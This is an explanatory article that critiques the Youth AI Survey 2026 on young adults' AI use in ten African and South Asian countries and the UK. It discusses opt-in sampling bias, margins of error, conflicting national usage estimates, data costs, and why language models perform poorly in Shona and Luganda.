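# The Youth AI Survey 2026: are young adults in poorer countries more positive about AI?

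## What the survey was and what it reported

The Youth AI Survey 2026 is an online questionnaire about how people aged 18 to 35 use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they expect from it. Researchers from the University of Cambridge, Makerere University in Uganda and the international youth charity Restless Development ran it in March 2026 and received 1,864 responses. Their published comparison covers ten countries in Africa and South Asia, with the United Kingdom as a contrast.

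Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini reported the survey's main finding in an article for the news site The Conversation, which allAfrica reprinted as *What Will AI Do for Us?* (7 July 2026). They write that young people in low- and middle-income countries "appear generally more optimistic" than their "western peers" about what AI can do for their work prospects and social lives. They add that debates in richer countries often focus on job losses, misinformation and mental health, whereas many of their respondents put more weight on the opportunities. Nearly 80% of participants expect AI to bring them better education and learning, the highest percentage in the article.

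### Origin, funding and publication

According to Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), fieldwork ran from 4 to 22 March 2026, and staff of all three organisations designed and administered the survey and analysed the answers. Barford, a social and economic geographer, is a research professor in Cambridge's Language Technology Lab. Mugeere is a senior lecturer in sociology and anthropology at Makerere and heads the department. Occhini is a postdoctoral researcher in the same lab as Barford, according to the author notes in Stuff (2026), a South African technology site that also reprinted the article.

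British public money paid for the work. The official record of the full report, *Work, study and leisure in the age of Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists two sponsors and no technology company. One sponsor is the International Science Partnerships Fund, which the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology manages. The other is EQUATE, a project on fairer language technology that won a European Research Council grant and gets its funding from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

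The partners launched the full survey two weeks after the article, on 21 July, in a webinar with 134 participants. Restless Development's *Youth AI Survey 2026 Launch Webinar Event Overview* (2026) names a Google public policy manager and the digital lead of Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, among the panellists, though neither organisation is listed as a sponsor in the official record.

Barford, Mugeere and Occhini write in their allAfrica article that they ran the survey because researchers knew little about how young adults outside rich countries use AI or feel about it. They connect this gap to a remark by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that the world cannot govern what it does not understand. Their claim is about young people in particular, since pollsters had already asked adults in some of these countries, including India, about AI.

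According to Restless Development, the partners intend to "explore opportunities" for a second survey with more countries, variables and kinds of stakeholder. They have set no date. A second survey would let them track change over time, provided they recruit people in much the same way. Otherwise, the answers could differ because the mix of respondents had changed.

### The countries and their income groups

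The ten countries are Angola, India, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Barford and colleagues call them "lower-income", a label that covers countries in two of the World Bank's four income groups, which are based on gross national income per person. The table combines the World Bank's country list with the thresholds that apply until the end of June 2027, taken from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

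| Income group | Income per person in 2025 | Countries in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Sierra Leone, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Angola, India, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | None |
| High | More than $14,375 | United Kingdom |

These groups were the same during the fieldwork. The World Bank revises them every July, and in 2026 only six countries moved, none of them in the survey's comparison (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). Togo, one of the six, left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per head. The boundaries are useful for sorting countries but are a rough guide to how people live.

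Eight of the ten "poorer countries" are lower-middle-income, a group whose upper income limit is almost four times its lower one. The survey included no upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil, China or South Africa. With no country between Zambia or India and the United Kingdom, it cannot show whether optimism about AI declines steadily as countries get richer or whether Britain is unusually pessimistic. The income groups are also based on national averages, not on the respondents' own incomes, and the respondents were mainly urban and mostly had at least a high school education.

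Accounts differ on where the 1,864 responses came from. In the article, Barford and colleagues say they came from a survey in ten countries, with the United Kingdom added for comparison. The charity Restless Development says they came from more than 65 countries, of which these eleven were the best represented. If the charity is right, any percentage for the ten countries alone is based on fewer people than the total suggests.

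### What counts as an AI tool

Neither the article nor the charity's summary formally defines an AI tool, so the meaning has to be inferred from the examples. The tool respondents used most was Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, followed by Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic. Respondents used such tools to learn skills, do academic work, look for jobs and find health information. An AI tool here is therefore mostly a program that takes a question or task in everyday language and writes an answer.

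The survey probably misses much other AI use. Restless Development describes a small minority of respondents who never "knowingly" use AI. Someone who scrolls through a social media feed is using AI, since it chooses the posts, but may well not think of it that way. Two people with identical phones and habits could therefore give different answers about how often they use AI. This is a problem for any survey on the subject, and a larger one when the most common tool sits inside a messaging app.

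### How surveys stand in for a population

Whether a survey describes a country's young adults, and not only the people who answered it, depends on how those people came to take part. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a polling organisation might draw districts at random, then households within them, then one adult in each household. In an opt-in sample, people choose to take part, so nobody's chance of being included is known.

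The Youth AI Survey was an opt-in survey that recruited at least some of its respondents through an open invitation. Restless Development's call, *The Youth AI Survey*, invited anyone aged 18 to 35 to complete a 10 to 15 minute online survey in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese for a chance to win a £100 voucher. It opened with questions about whether AI was taking over the world and whether the reader was worried about its future. The call could not recruit people without a working internet connection, and it gave people with no interest in AI little reason to take part. It might have attracted both enthusiasts and worriers, so it is hard to tell from the call alone which way this skewed the answers.

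Researchers can correct some of the imbalance in a sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age or education. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates make up 80% of a sample but only 20% of the population. Each graduate's answer then counts as a quarter of an answer (20 divided by 80), and everyone else's counts as four (80 divided by 20). If 90% of the graduates and 60% of the others are hopeful about AI, weighting lowers the overall figure from 84% to 66%. But weighting can correct only for traits that researchers have measured and whose share in the population they know. Graduates who click on a link about AI may differ from those who ignore it, and weighting by education won't remove that difference.

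The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in drawing a probability sample. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve. If pollsters drew many random samples of the same size, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. It is then 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 9.8 with 100. To halve the margin, pollsters need four times as many respondents.

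Afrobarometer, a research network that polls the public across Africa, has surveyed Uganda, one of the ten countries. The national results in its *Ugandans prioritise education and job creation for young people* (2026) have a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, which by the formula takes about 3,000 interviews.

For a sample of 1,864, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 2.3 points. That figure would mean little for the Youth AI Survey, because the formula assumes a random sample. In an opt-in survey, the main uncertainty is about who chose to answer, so a large sample can have a small calculated margin of error and still give wrong results.

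Comparing two countries is harder still, because chance affects both figures. Even with truly random samples of 100 people in each country and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. A ten-point gap between Nepal and the United Kingdom, for example, could easily be due to chance.

### The claims inside the headline

The article's opening sentence combines a claim about work, a claim about social life and a comparison with other young people, any of which could be true without the others.

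The article's direct evidence of hope about work is that half of the respondents expected AI to improve their employment and economic opportunities within five years. But in each country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about its effect on their income. The same person can expect AI to help them find a job and fear that it will lower the pay. The hopeful answers alone therefore do not show whether these young adults are optimistic on balance. To show that they are more optimistic than people elsewhere, one would also need British or American respondents' answers to the same question.

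The claim about social life has much less support. The full text of the article, as reprinted in Stuff, has no figure for how respondents expect AI to affect their friendships, family life or free time. Restless Development's account of the launch reports optimism about education and employment but more concern about online safety and misinformation. Those concerns relate to social life at least as much as to work, and they count against the claim. The results on education, however strong, can't support a claim about social life.

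It is not clear who the "western peers" are. In the copy at allAfrica, the phrase links to a Time magazine article about teenagers, AI risk and lawmakers, but the survey's respondents were adults aged up to 35. The contrast with "debates in higher-income countries" is also weak, because journalists, politicians and campaigners conduct most public debate, and young people in those countries may be more positive about AI than those debates suggest.

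The survey's Western group is its British respondents, who answered the same questionnaire in the same weeks as the others. Barford and colleagues report that young men in the United Kingdom felt more negative about AI and work than young men elsewhere in the survey, and that ethical concerns played a larger part in limiting British use. Restless Development adds that the reported impact of AI on finding employment and earning income was smallest in the United Kingdom. This last result concerns AI's effects so far rather than people's hopes for it. Volunteers from one country are also a narrow basis for conclusions about the West. Other polls could broaden that basis, and some have better samples, but they use different questions and cover different age groups, so a gap between their results and these may come from the wording as much as from the people.

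## Who answered and whom they can speak for

### An open call in four languages

Restless Development posted its call for respondents on its Youth Collective's website, on a page that also invited readers to join the collective. Anyone who followed the link could fill in the form. People who find such a page are likely to have some contact with a youth charity already, as members, volunteers or friends of volunteers, and are probably better connected than most people their age. The two universities may have spread the link in other ways, though neither the press article nor the charity's summary describes any.

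Language also limited who could take part, because the form came only in four European languages. A Tanzanian who reads only Swahili or a Nepali who reads only Nepali could not answer it. In most of the ten countries people learn English mainly at school, so the form also selected for schooling. In allAfrica, Barford and colleagues quote two respondents, a Zimbabwean student and a Ugandan woman, who complain that AI tools handle Shona and Luganda badly. The survey offered neither language, so the young adults who depend on them, and have the most reason to complain, could not take part. By contrast, interviewers for PSB Insights' *African Youth Survey 2026* (2026) met 4,901 people aged 18 to 24 face to face and offered a range of local languages.

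According to the article, many of the young people rely on basic phones, on which a 10-to-15-minute online survey would be hard to complete. Some respondents may have borrowed a better phone, or the partners' staff may have helped them. If staff did help, the sample may include some people whom the web page alone would not have reached.

The article, the charity's summary and its account of the launch don't give the number of respondents in each country, the number who came through each partner, or the split by sex, age and level of education. They don't mention weighting, so the percentages may be raw counts. They also don't mention any check for people who filled in the form twice, a familiar risk when an open link comes with a prize. Before quoting a figure for a single country, a reader would need that country's count, which may be in the full report.

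### Eleven countries or more than 65

The article covers eleven countries, while Restless Development reports "more than 65". Both figures can be right if 1,864 is the total for everyone who answered and the article leaves out the smaller countries. The form's French and Spanish versions support this reading. Neither is a national official language in any of the eleven countries, so the partners evidently expected answers from elsewhere.

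This makes it unclear whom some of the percentages describe. According to the article, nearly 80% of "our participants" expect better education and learning from AI. A few paragraphs later, the share among people from lower-income countries is "more than seven in ten". The first figure may cover all respondents, including the British, while the second presumably covers only those from lower-income countries. The difference is small here, but comparing the ten countries with the United Kingdom requires separate figures for the two groups.

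### How large each national group can be

The eleven countries had an average of at most 164 respondents each. The survey's 1,864 respondents came from more than 65 countries, so at least 55 of them came from outside the eleven, leaving no more than 1,809. If the other countries supplied 300 people, to take a hypothetical figure, the average would fall to 142. The groups are also unlikely to be equal, so some countries probably had far fewer respondents than others.

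Even with 169 people and a truly random sample, the margin of error would be wide:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 169) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

If half of 169 randomly chosen Zambians were hopeful about AI, the plausible range for all young Zambians would run from 42.5% to 57.5%. The margin on the difference between two such countries would be 10.7 points. Barford and colleagues also compare men with women within single countries. In Tanzania and Zambia, for instance, they found young women even more upbeat than young men. If each sex made up half of a sample of 169, or about 84 people, the margin for each would be 10.7 points and the margin on the difference about 15.

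Pooling the ten countries would improve the comparison with Britain only to a limited extent, because the British group would still have only 169 respondents. The pooled group would have up to 1,690 respondents and a margin of error of 2.4 points, but the margin on the difference between it and Britain would be 7.9 points, compared with 7.5 for Britain alone. The precision of the survey's main comparison therefore depends more on the number of British respondents than on the total of 1,864.

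These margins of error apply only to random samples, and adding respondents would not correct the bias in an opt-in sample. Suppose a city has 10,000 young adults, half of whom are hopeful about AI. A charity posts a survey link, and 2% of the hopeful people respond but only 1% of the others do. The sample has 100 hopeful people and 50 others, so the estimate is 67% hopeful, with a calculated margin of error of 7.5 points. If the charity advertises more widely and the response rates rise to 20% and 10%, the sample grows to 1,500 and the calculated margin falls to 2.4 points, but the estimate is still 67% when the true figure is 50%.

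Nobody can tell from the sample alone how much more likely hopeful people were to answer. One remedy is to survey a representative sample as well, as the polling company Savanta did in a report for the British government. Savanta used representative panels as its main evidence and an open public consultation as a secondary, "self-selecting" source. Where the two disagreed, it treated the difference as information about the people most motivated to respond. The Youth AI Survey has only a self-selecting sample, so it can describe what connected and interested young adults think, but not how far they differ from everyone else.

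### Urban and well schooled

The respondents are mainly urban and most have finished high school or university, so they differ from the population of the ten countries as a whole. Kenya's 2019 census and India's 2011 census, the last that India completed, both counted 31% of the population as urban. India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 found that 41% of women and 50% of men aged 15 to 49 had at least ten years of education. Finishing high school in India takes twelve years.

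These comparisons are rough. Towns have grown since the censuses, and people under 35 have usually had more schooling than people in their forties. Definitions of "urban" also vary. The United Nations changed its classification in November 2025 and now counts about four in five people in the world as living in towns and cities. Someone on the edge of a small town could reasonably say they do or don't live in an urban area. But even after adjusting for these differences, a mainly urban group of high school leavers and graduates would probably not be representative of young Indians or Kenyans.

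Surveys can reach people with less schooling. In the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) by UNDP, the UN's development agency, one in four respondents had no more than a primary education. UNDP conducted most of the interviews by telephone, which required neither internet access nor the ability to read.

The urban tilt matters because rural and urban life differ in ways directly relevant to the survey's questions. Afrobarometer's *From aspiration to action* reports that 66% of young people in rural Africa are outside both education and employment, compared with 45% in urban areas. A mainly urban sample therefore has too many students and workers, and too few young people who are neither working nor studying, for whom new economic opportunities would matter most.

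### Two figures for AI use in Kenya

Kenya is the clearest example of how much the choice of respondents can change a result. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares two recent estimates. In one, 97.5% of online adults had used AI in the past month, the highest rate in the world. In the other, the rate of AI use was 8.7%.

The higher figure comes from GWI, a research company that surveyed more than 240,000 people in 54 large economies in the last quarter of 2025. The analyst Kemp (2026) published it in the mid-year update to a regular series of reports on internet use. The lower figure comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The company's researchers started with anonymised data on how people use its products, then adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

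| | GWI survey | Microsoft estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 97.5% | 8.7% |
| United Kingdom | 62.8% | 42.2% |
| Population | Internet users aged 16 and over | Everyone aged 15 to 64 |
| What counts as use | Any AI tool, including AI functions in programs such as Microsoft Office or Canva | A generative AI product, such as a chatbot |
| Period | Past month, asked in late 2025 | January to March 2026 |
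| Evidence | What people reported | Usage data, scaled up |

The most obvious difference is that GWI leaves out everyone who is offline, but that alone can't explain the gap. If every offline Kenyan counted as a non-user, the 8.7% and 97.5% figures would agree only if about 9% of Kenyans were online (8.7 divided by 97.5), far below Microsoft's figure of 65.7% for internet access across the Global South. If Kenya matched that average, GWI's 97.5% of internet users would still be about 64% of the population.

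The rest of the gap must come from what each source counts as AI and how it measures use. GWI's definition is so broad that it counts someone who lets Canva touch up a picture as an AI user. Microsoft's data come from its own platforms, but Kenyans mostly go online by phone. Omboki, writing for the Kenyan site Talk Africa, cites the national communications regulator's finding that 97.6% of Kenyan users rely on smartphones, while laptops account for about 5%. Microsoft probably observes little of what happens on those phones and could easily miss someone who asks Meta AI questions in WhatsApp, so its figure for Kenya depends heavily on the adjustments.

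The choice of measure also reverses the comparison with Britain. Kenyans use AI much more than Britons do in GWI's survey, but Microsoft estimates that the British rate is almost five times the Kenyan one. This may be because Kenyans who are online use AI more than Britons who are online, while a far smaller share of all Kenyans use it. The Youth AI Survey, like GWI's, covers only people who answer online surveys. Its respondents in poorer countries could therefore be more enthusiastic than its British ones even if the same isn't true of young adults in general.

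### AI use in the other countries

Microsoft's estimates for the rest of the ten countries are also low. India has the highest at 17.6%, followed by Nepal at 14.2%, Zambia at 13.1% and Angola at 10.9%. Nigeria and Sierra Leone both have 10.1%, Zimbabwe 8.5%, and Tanzania and Uganda both 7.6%. Some values match because Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries where it lacks enough data, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Nigeria and Sierra Leone share their value with ten other West African countries in all three periods that Microsoft reports. Tanzania and Uganda share theirs with six neighbours, and Angola has the same figures as Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique. So five of the ten countries seem to have no national estimate. Kenya appears to have its own, because its earlier values don't match any other country's.

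Restless Development reports that 64.4% of the respondents use AI daily. Microsoft's rates are only between 7.6% and 17.6%, even though it counts anyone who used a generative AI product at all during the quarter. The respondents are younger than Microsoft's population, and young people use AI more, but age explains only part of the gap. In GWI's worldwide data, 89.4% of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used AI in the past month, compared with 81.2% of all internet users aged 16 and over. Even if Microsoft misses most AI use on phones, daily users are very probably much more common among the respondents than among young adults in their countries.

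Household surveys offer a check that does not depend on Microsoft's products. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers, in each of ten countries. None of these countries is among the ten in the Youth AI Survey, and several, such as Brazil, Mexico and Serbia, are richer. On average, 38% of the children had ever used AI, with national figures from 18% to 50%, compared with 12% of the parents.

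UNICEF asked whether people had ever used AI, giving generative products such as ChatGPT as examples. Interviewing ended in early 2025, over a year before the Youth AI Survey, and use has surely grown since. The Youth AI Survey's respondents are also between UNICEF's two generations in age, so neither UNICEF figure is directly comparable. Still, the gap between the 12% or 38% who had ever used AI and the 64.4% who use it every day is large for one year's growth to explain.

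UNICEF's results also suggest that education is more closely linked to AI use than living in an urban or rural area is. In most of the countries, urban and rural children used AI at similar rates, probably because the survey included only children who were already online. In all but one country, parents with more education were more likely to have used AI. An online survey that over-represents graduates may therefore overstate AI use even if it includes many rural respondents.

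### What a different mix of users would do to the results

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of daily users are hopeful about AI and 60% of everyone else. In a sample with 64% daily users, the overall share of hopeful people is:

0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 60% = 73%

In a population where only 10% use AI every day, it is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 60% = 62%

The 11-point drop between the two lines comes entirely from the different mix of people. A majority remains hopeful in this example because non-users are fairly hopeful too. If only 30% of non-users were hopeful, the hopeful share would be 62% in the sample but 35% in the population. The size of the correction depends on how much daily users' views differ from other people's, which is hard to estimate because the survey includes few people who never use AI.

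The same arithmetic can create a gap between countries. If 64% of respondents in the ten countries were daily users but only 40% in Britain were, and each group had the same views in both places, 73% would be hopeful in the ten countries and 68% in Britain. Ruling this out would require comparing daily users in the ten countries with daily users in Britain, and doing the same for the other respondents.

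A sample with fewer daily AI users would probably show less worry as well as less hope, because Restless Development found that daily users were also the most concerned about AI's risks. Many non-users may have no settled view. In UNICEF's survey, 23% of children gave no answer when asked about their concerns, and most of those had never used AI. A representative survey of the ten countries might therefore find many more people who don't know.

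Selection probably also differs between rich and poor countries. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the Global North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. An online form can in principle reach nearly every young adult in Britain, but in Uganda or Sierra Leone it reaches only those who can pay for data and read one of four European languages. British respondents also chose to take part and may be unusual in other ways. But because fewer young Ugandans could take part at all, some of any gap in optimism between the two groups may reflect who was able to respond.

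## How the respondents use AI and what holds them back

Of the 1,864 people who answered the Youth AI Survey, 64.4% (about 1,200) use AI daily, and Restless Development reports that another fifth use it weekly. Roughly 15% use it less often or never. Many of the regular users complain of expensive data, weak connections and tools that handle their languages badly.

### Countries and tools

Restless Development reports that respondents in Tanzania and Kenya use AI widely and for several purposes, while those in India and Angola use it less. Microsoft's estimates put these countries in nearly the opposite order, with India first and Tanzania last. Both rankings could be right, because the survey's online form probably reached a less typical group of young adults in Tanzania than in India. The survey's ranking is therefore weak evidence about AI use in each country as a whole.

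Another Indian survey, Head Held High Foundation's *Insights into Bharat's AI Generation* (2026), covers 3,005 people aged 18 to 29, of whom 55% use AI almost daily. The foundation, a non-profit that runs youth programmes, calls them rural youth. Most come from in or around small towns, but at least 13% gave their location as Hyderabad, Lucknow, Kolkata or Surat, all cities of more than a million people. Of the respondents, 59% were students and only 12% had a degree, so heavy use is not confined to graduates. The foundation doesn't explain how it found its respondents, so its 55% is no more reliable as an estimate for young Indians than the Youth AI Survey's figures.

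The foundation also describes 17% of its respondents as non-users, which is misleading because most of them (11% of the whole sample) said they use AI whenever they need it. Another 4% had tried it only once, and 2% had stopped.

The two surveys differ on which tools are popular. In India, 86% of the foundation's respondents had used ChatGPT and 61% had used Google's Gemini. In the Youth AI Survey, Meta AI came first and Claude second, and Barford and colleagues do not mention ChatGPT in allAfrica. Meta AI's lead is easy to understand, because anyone with WhatsApp already has it and many African phone companies sell cheap bundles that work only for WhatsApp or social media. Claude's second place is harder to explain, but it may reflect the wording of the question or the social circles from which the partners recruited. Without a figure for ChatGPT, the ranking is a poor basis for claims about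 which company young Africans prefer.

### Study, skills and income

Restless Development reports that learning skills was the most common use of AI in every country in the Youth AI Survey, and in both rural and urban areas. Academic work was the other main use. But among the foundation's Indian respondents, only 17% used AI to learn new skills, while 63% used it to find answers to school or college questions and 57% to study or practise for exams.

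The answer categories probably explain part of the contrast. One of the foundation's interviewees, a 20-year-old from West Bengal, built a drone for a college project with ChatGPT's help. He finished in about a month, and would have expected to spend more than six months learning from guides and YouTube. He could reasonably have ticked either answer, because he was learning to code and assemble electronics as part of his college work. The foundation's respondents were also younger, half of them 21 or under, and students have more exams to prepare for than people in their thirties.

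Few respondents in either survey make money with AI. In the Youth AI Survey, 14% said they earn income directly from AI tools, or about 260 people if the figure covers all respondents. In the Indian survey, 14% used AI for business or earning-related work. The questions differ, so the matching figures are a coincidence. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement uses AI for business, but might not say that the income comes from AI. The word "directly" is also ambiguous. It could cover someone who sells AI-made pictures, someone paid to label data for an AI company, or a freelance writer who uses a chatbot for first drafts.

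Frequent users do more kinds of things with AI. The foundation found that 23% of regular users turned to it for earning or business, compared with 11% of light users. For jobs and forms, the shares were 33% of regular users and 19% of light users. The foundation thinks people start with study, move on to language and communication, and eventually use AI for jobs and earning. That may be right, but it surveyed each person only once, so it did not observe anyone moving between these stages. People who run a business or need a job may simply have more reason to use AI often.

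Greater use of AI does not go with greater perceived benefit across countries either. Indian respondents in the Youth AI Survey used AI less than most, but Restless Development reports that AI's perceived effect on finding work and earning income was largest in India and Tanzania.

### Differences between men and women

Young men in the Youth AI Survey used AI more than young women for most purposes. Barford and colleagues report that 33% of men and 17% of women had used it to search for work. Women used it more than men for social media and health information. If half the respondents were women and the sample were random, the margin of error on the 16-point gap in job searching would be about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

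The Indian survey also found men ahead in uses connected with work, but by less, and women ahead in study and writing.

| Use of AI | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Youth AI Survey** | | |
| Searching for work | 33% | 17% |
| **Head Held High Foundation** | | |
| CVs and job applications | 28% | 21% |
| Business or earning | 18% | 11% |
| Learning new skills | 20% | 15% |
| Study and exam help | 61% | 66% |
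| Learning or translating languages | 42% | 49% |
| Chatting as with a friend | 25% | 32% |

Barford and colleagues attribute the gender gap in AI use for job searches to women's poorer access to data and technology and to social roles, such as women's larger share of care work. Social roles could create the gap by keeping some women from looking for work at all. If, to take invented figures, 66% of the men but only 34% of the women were looking for work, half of the job-seekers of each sex would be using AI, and the difference in job-seeking would explain the whole gap. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know what share of job-seekers of each sex use AI.

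Men were also more likely than women to say they had "a lot" of AI knowledge (38% to 23%), though the survey didn't test what they knew. Barford and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects both confidence and different levels of use. They link to an American study by Eszter Hargittai and Steven Shafer, *Differences in Actual and Perceived Online Skills* (2006), which gave people tasks to complete on the web. Men and women did about equally well, although the women rated their skills lower. The same could be true of AI, but the survey's gap in use suggests that some of the difference in knowledge is real.

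### The price of data

In all eight African countries except Nigeria, more than half of the respondents said high data costs limit their access to AI. Restless Development describes the cost of internet access as a barrier in nearly all the countries, but British respondents more often mentioned ethical objections.

The usual yardstick for affordability is the UN Broadband Commission's target that, by 2025, basic broadband in developing countries should cost no more than 2% of average income, measured as gross national income per person. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, found in *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) that 130 of 205 economies met the target for mobile broadband in 2025.

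Uganda and Sierra Leone show how demanding the target is in a poor country. Both are in the World Bank's low-income group, so average income there is at most $1,175 a year:

$1,175 / 12 = $97.92 a month

0.02 × $97.92 = $1.96

A monthly bundle would therefore have to cost no more than $1.96 in either country to meet the target. ITU (2025) reports that 5 gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 10% of average monthly income in nine out of ten low-income economies. If Uganda and Sierra Leone are among them, that much data costs more than five times the target share there, or more than $9.79 on a monthly income of $97.92.

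Figures based on average income understate the burden on poorer people. ITU estimates that the same bundle takes about 20% of the income of the poorest 40% in low-income and least developed countries. The calculation also excludes the price of a phone, because ITU (2025) counts only the recurring cost of using a network.

The worldwide median price of mobile broadband fell from 1.4% to 1.2% of average income in a year, according to ITU (2026). The median is 6.1% in the least developed countries, a UN category that included six of the ten countries when ITU published its figures in November. But landlocked developing countries met the 2% target as a group for the first time this year, and Nepal, Uganda and Zambia belong to both groups. These medians show that data is generally expensive in poor countries, but not how expensive it is in Uganda.

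How people buy data also affects what they pay. Research ICT Africa's *RAMP index insights* (2026) tracks packages as small as 100 megabytes and as short as one day, which suit people who earn day by day. Larger bundles are usually better value. In ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2024), the worldwide median price was 1.5% of average income for 5 gigabytes and 1.8% for 10, so twice the data cost only a fifth more. People who can't pay for a month in advance miss that discount.

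Text chat uses very little data. If a question and its answer take 100 kilobytes, a generous allowance for a few hundred words and the app's background traffic, one gigabyte covers 10,000 exchanges. Pictures, spoken conversations and the video lessons that students watch alongside a chatbot use far more. Many respondents who say that data prices limit their use of AI probably mean that they can't afford to be online all the time, so a chatbot that used half as much data would not help them much.

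Data costs seemed to be less of a problem in an earlier survey of young Africans. According to Africa Briefing's *Digital connectivity vital for African youth but risks loom*, 41% considered the price of data fair or a bargain, and only 10% said they could not afford digital access at all, down from 23% two years before. The two surveys' results are compatible, since up to 59% in the earlier one did not call the price fair. The Youth AI Survey's figure may even be too low for young adults in general, because people who could not afford data would have struggled to take part.

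Nigeria's position is uncertain because the survey averaged fewer than 170 respondents per country, so a result slightly under half and another slightly over it may differ only by chance. If the difference is real, competition between phone companies may help explain it, since ITU names this as an important reason for lower prices and Nigeria has a large market with several companies.

### Connections, phones and skills

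Respondents also mentioned basic phones, weak internet connections and a lack of digital skills. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. 5G networks reach 4% of the population in low-income countries and 86% in high-income countries. On ITU's connectivity index, which combines ten measures including coverage, use and price, Africa averages 59 points out of 100 and Europe 93 (CADE, *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*, 2026).

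Text chatbots work on older networks, since even 3G can carry a few paragraphs in seconds if the signal holds. Weak coverage matters more when a student uploads photographs of a textbook or talks to the assistant. Weak coverage may be one reason mobile subscribers in low-income countries use an average of 3.4 gigabytes a month, about a sixth of the 20 gigabytes in high-income countries, though price must also play a large part.

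A basic phone is a more serious obstacle, because it typically has a small screen and number keys and can't run most AI apps. If many respondents rely on such phones, the high rate of daily use is surprising, unless some of them share a smartphone, use a computer at a college or internet café, or also own a better phone. "Daily use" could therefore range from a few minutes on a friend's phone to several hours on their own device.

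The foundation reports that more respondents in the Indian survey named not knowing how to use AI well as an obstacle (35%) than phone or internet problems (29%) or language (25%). Yet 85% said they would use AI more if they had better devices and connections. It is easy to agree with a statement like that, so the 29% is probably the better estimate of how many people feel held back by equipment.

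These obstacles don't seem to discourage young people from using AI. *Strengthening Young Africa's AI Skills*, by Onuoha, Donner and Brewster, draws on interviews with 332 young people in seven African countries. Caribou, which published the study, says the interviewees see AI as necessary for work and study, whatever the price of data. Interviews like these can explain why people keep using AI, but they don't show how many give up. At the survey's launch webinar, the Kenyan software engineer Joseph Liban warned that AI becomes "an inequality magnifier when access barriers persist", according to Restless Development. If AI does help people to learn or find work, those who can afford to use it freely will gain the most.

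### Why AI models do worse in Shona and Luganda

Language is also an obstacle, and cheaper data would not remove it. A Ugandan respondent complained that AI "barely knows the spellings" of Luganda. AI has the same weakness in many African languages, and the problem begins with how companies train their models.

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The more examples it has of a language, the better it can learn that language's words, grammar and typical subjects. Shona has about 14 million speakers, but there is far less Shona on the web than that number suggests, because Zimbabweans do much of their official, academic and commercial writing in English.

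Before the model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. Developers commonly build this list by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the pair that appears together most often in a sample of text, until the list is full. English makes up much of the sample, so a common English word usually gets its own entry. A Shona word rarely does, so the tokeniser has to split it into smaller pieces.

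The structure of Shona verbs makes this worse. *Ndinokuda*, "I love you", is a single word with four parts: *ndi* (I), *no* (present tense), *ku* (you) and *da* (love). Luganda builds verbs similarly. Because the parts combine freely, any one form of a verb is rare even in a large collection of text. The tokeniser splits words without using grammar, so it may also cut in the wrong places and produce fragments that mean nothing by themselves.

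Companies that build apps on top of a model usually pay for each token. If a question takes twice as many tokens in Shona as in English, it costs them twice as much to process, and an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long to generate. The fair comparison is between whole messages, because a single Shona word such as *ndinokuda* can translate to three English words, and counting tokens per word would exaggerate the difference. People who use Meta AI for free don't pay this extra cost, but a Zimbabwean company that wanted to sell a Shona tutor would.

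Longer chains of tokens also leave more room for mistakes. If a model chooses each token correctly 99% of the time, it gets a four-token word right only about 96% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), so it makes errors in about four times as many words as it would if each word were one token. The real error rate is harder to calculate because each token influences the next. The model is also likely to make more errors per token in a language it has seen less of.

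*IrokoBench* (2025), by David Adelani and colleagues, tested language models in 17 African languages, including Shona and Luganda. It used human-translated questions on school mathematics, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The models did markedly worse in the African languages than in English or French. Some of the larger models improved when the researchers first machine-translated the questions into English, which suggests that some of their errors came from difficulty with the language rather than the questions themselves. *AfroBench* (2025), by Jessica Ojo and colleagues, compared models on 64 African languages and again found a large gap with English. Results also varied with the amount of text available in each language, which is consistent with scarce training text being a main cause.

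Both teams tested models that companies have since replaced, so their scores don't describe the chatbots respondents were using in March 2026. The complaints about Shona and Luganda suggest that the problem still existed then, but there are too few to show how large it was.

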